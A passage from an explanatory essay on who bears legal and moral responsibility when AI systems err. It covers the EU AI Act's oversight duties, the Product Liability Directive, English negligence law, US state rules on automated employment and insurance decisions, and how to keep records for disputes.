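Knowing about automation bias does little to protect people from it. Most participants in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues thought the advice had not affected their judgement, and a half-hour talk on the subject would probably not have changed that. The housing office could give its officials such a talk and six minutes for each file, and claim to have met its duties. Mr Costa's lawyer could reply that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in six minutes, or that "support" includes enough time. Article 14 sets no minimum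 time and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many of the model's mistakes the officials catch.

Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties for it. A hospital might well do this by adopting a written policy of using a chatbot to allocate intensive-care beds. It is less clear whether three clinicians who once pasted two files into a browser would have changed the system's purpose for the whole hospital.

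None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, confirms that this law is in force. It is separate from the proposal on the GDPR, which is unfinished. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

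A housing office that signs a three-year contract now will still be using the model when the duties begin, so it should require the developer to meet Article 14 from the start. The postponement does not change what the officials deserve blame for. An official who has no power to override the model is no more to blame for its mistakes in 2026 than in 2028.

### Who pays when software causes harm?

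Regulators can fine organisations that break the AI Act, but the fines don't go to the people harmed. For some of those people, the most useful new law is the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product and, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*, counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

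The directive applies to products that a company puts on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products from that day under neither set of rules. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help Mr Costa if the office wrongly stopped his payments and he fell behind with his rent. He could appeal the decision and, if the office had broken the GDPR, claim compensation under that law for financial loss and distress.

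Mrs Adler's death is the kind of harm the directive covers. If her family sued the developer, they would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused her death. Several rules would help them:

- If their claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court does the same if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
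- If the defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the family shows that what it presumes is likely.

The developer can rebut all these presumptions. The help for complex cases is also limited, because the family must still produce enough evidence to make its case likely. It helps most in countries where courts would otherwise demand near certainty.

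Even with this help, the causal link could be hard to establish. Suppose again that Mrs Adler had a 64 per cent chance of survival with the bed and 20 per cent without it, and that anyone who would survive without the bed would also survive with it. Of 100 patients like her, 20 would live either way, 44 would live only with the bed, and 36 would die either way. She died without it, so she was in one of the last two groups, and the chance that the bed would have saved her is 44 out of 80, or 55 per cent. A court that asked only whether the bed would more likely than not have saved her would narrowly find that it would.

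If her chance without the bed had been 45 per cent, the same calculation would give 19 out of 55, or about 35 per cent, and the claim might fail even though the model's mistake and the committee's carelessness were the same. The family would also need to show that the committee would have chosen her if the model had read the wheelchair note correctly.

The developer might argue that the model only gave advice. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not liable under the old product rules for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court reasoned that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper defective. The family could reply that the new directive makes software a product, and that software which misreads a patient's file is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. No court has yet had the chance to apply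 the new rules to a language model.

The developer could also claim that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though the directive lets member states restrict or remove this defence. Philosophers who discuss whether ignorance excuses usually consider what the particular person knew or should have realised. The legal test is stricter because the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect.

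The committee's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed the family, because under the directive a manufacturer remains liable for all the damage even if someone else's act or omission contributed to it. The family might therefore recover everything from a developer that deserved a minor share of the blame. This is a good way to compensate people who can't be expected to work out the shares themselves, but it makes the amount each party pays poor evidence of how much it was at fault.

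### Careless staff and their employers

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a person's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive leaves national negligence law in place. Mrs Adler's family would therefore get the EU's help with evidence if they sued the developer over a defective product, but would depend on their national courts for any such help if they sued the hospital for negligence.

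In England, which is outside the EU, a doctor has generally not been negligent since the Bolam case of 1957 if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did. In the Bolitho case of 1997, the House of Lords added that a court can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. Whether a doctor followed or overruled a machine does not by itself decide whether she was negligent. If most intensive-care units came to accept summaries without opening the notes behind them, that custom would help the committee in court, unless the judge found it illogical. It would do less to excuse the members morally if they knew that such summaries were often wrong.

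The law is sometimes harsher than a moral judgement would be. English courts don't lower the standard of care because a doctor is new to her post, and they don't treat exhaustion as a general excuse. A junior doctor at the end of a double shift may be legally negligent for missing the date on the wheelchair note, even though most of the moral blame belongs to the person who drew up the rota.

She would seldom pay the damages herself, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. But this kind of claim requires a negligent employee, so the family's lawyer has a reason to focus on one clinician's mistake even when the real problem was the twenty-minute limit or an untested model. The clinician is then found negligent, although the hospital pays. A claim that the hospital itself was negligent in how it bought the model or organised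 the review would often fit the events better, but it would probably need more evidence from inside the hospital.

| Claim over Mrs Adler's death | Who usually pays | What the family has to show, besides causation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The developer | The model was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Negligence by a clinician | The hospital, as her employer | She fell below the standard of a competent clinician |
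| Negligence by the hospital itself | The hospital | It chose, tested or organised the use of the model carelessly |

### What do American states require?

In the United States, some of the most specific rules concern employment and health insurance. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have covered hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. HR Dive reports that he objected because it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

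The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower one, SB 947. A California Senate press release gives the final votes as 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, and the bill was with Newsom by early September 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The bill also requires employers that rely primarily on such a system to provide human review, notice and access to data. Employers should check the bill's status and starting date before acting on these details.

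The reviewer must do more than sign off. According to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*, a human must "review and corroborate" a decision that rests mainly on the system. Suppose warehouse software marks a packer as slow on 12 shifts and recommends dismissing him. A manager who only rereads the 12 figures has reviewed the recommendation but not corroborated it. If she asks about those shifts and learns that his scanner was broken on nine of them, she has a reason to keep him that the software did not account for.

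An employer could try to get around the word "primarily" by adding a manager's vague impression to the software's figures and claiming that the software was only one factor among several. As in the SCHUFA case, a court could test this claim by counting how often managers followed the software's recommendations to dismiss workers.

State insurance rules focus more on who makes the decision. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change treatment based on medical necessity. An AI tool that an insurer uses for these decisions must consider the patient's own history and may not rely only on group data. Arizona has required a doctor to review such denials using independent medical judgement since mid-2026. Texas goes further and forbids automated systems from making these denials even in part,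 though insurers may use them for administrative work and fraud detection.

California's rule about group data seems to forbid insurers from ending a patient's treatment just because similar patients had left by day 17. But it would not have protected Frances Walter, because federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans from state insurance law. Federal rules now require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances.

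A requirement that a doctor make the decision is easy to satisfy on paper. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials prepared by software. Cigna disputed this account. If the report is right, a licensed doctor signed every denial, but 1.2 seconds is too short to weigh a patient's history. Arizona's requirement that doctors use independent judgement addresses this problem better, provided that a regulator checks how long doctors take and which records they open.

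### Who has the records?

An organisation that has to explain a decision often can't find out how it was made, though many of these rules assume it can. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written by Piernot and Ana Jankov in November 2026, points out that the user, the software supplier, the hosting company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence. Company logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned a score into a refusal. A supplier may also replace the model between the decision and the complaint.

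Suppose the housing office stops Mr Costa's payments in April and he appeals in October. The office still has his file and the recommendation, but the developer updated the model in June and a contractor changed the instructions in August without keeping the old ones. Running his file again might produce a different answer, which would show nothing about the April recommendation.

Courts can order a company to hand over records, but not ones that it never made or has deleted. When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, developers and deployers will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A family that learned of a defect two years after a death could still sue, although the logs might have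 been lawfully deleted 18 months earlier. The family could argue that the missing logs should count as a failure to disclose, so that the court presumes a defect. But a developer could reasonably answer that it had kept the logs for as long as the law required.

Getting the records may also become harder. In another Amsterdam case, six Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to find out how the company's software affected their work. In 2023 the court ordered Uber, and the similar company Ola in a related case, to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the Commission's proposed GDPR changes would have affected such cases. They concluded that a company could more easily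 refuse a worker's request by arguing that she wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute. The member states' October position would also change how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

An organisation can avoid much of this trouble when it buys the system. Its contract can require the developer to give notice of every change, label each output with the version that produced it, and keep old versions available for rerunning disputed cases. The organisation should store the instructions, the retrieved documents and the threshold with every decision that seriously harms someone, and keep them until the deadline for a claim has passed. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but a realistic prospect of a legal claim is a good reason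 to keep it.

The housing office doesn't need the developer to explain its own official's reasons. If she recorded in April that two letters to Mr Costa had been returned and that his landlord had found the flat empty, the office can tell him this in October and he can dispute it, even if nobody can reconstruct what the model did by then.
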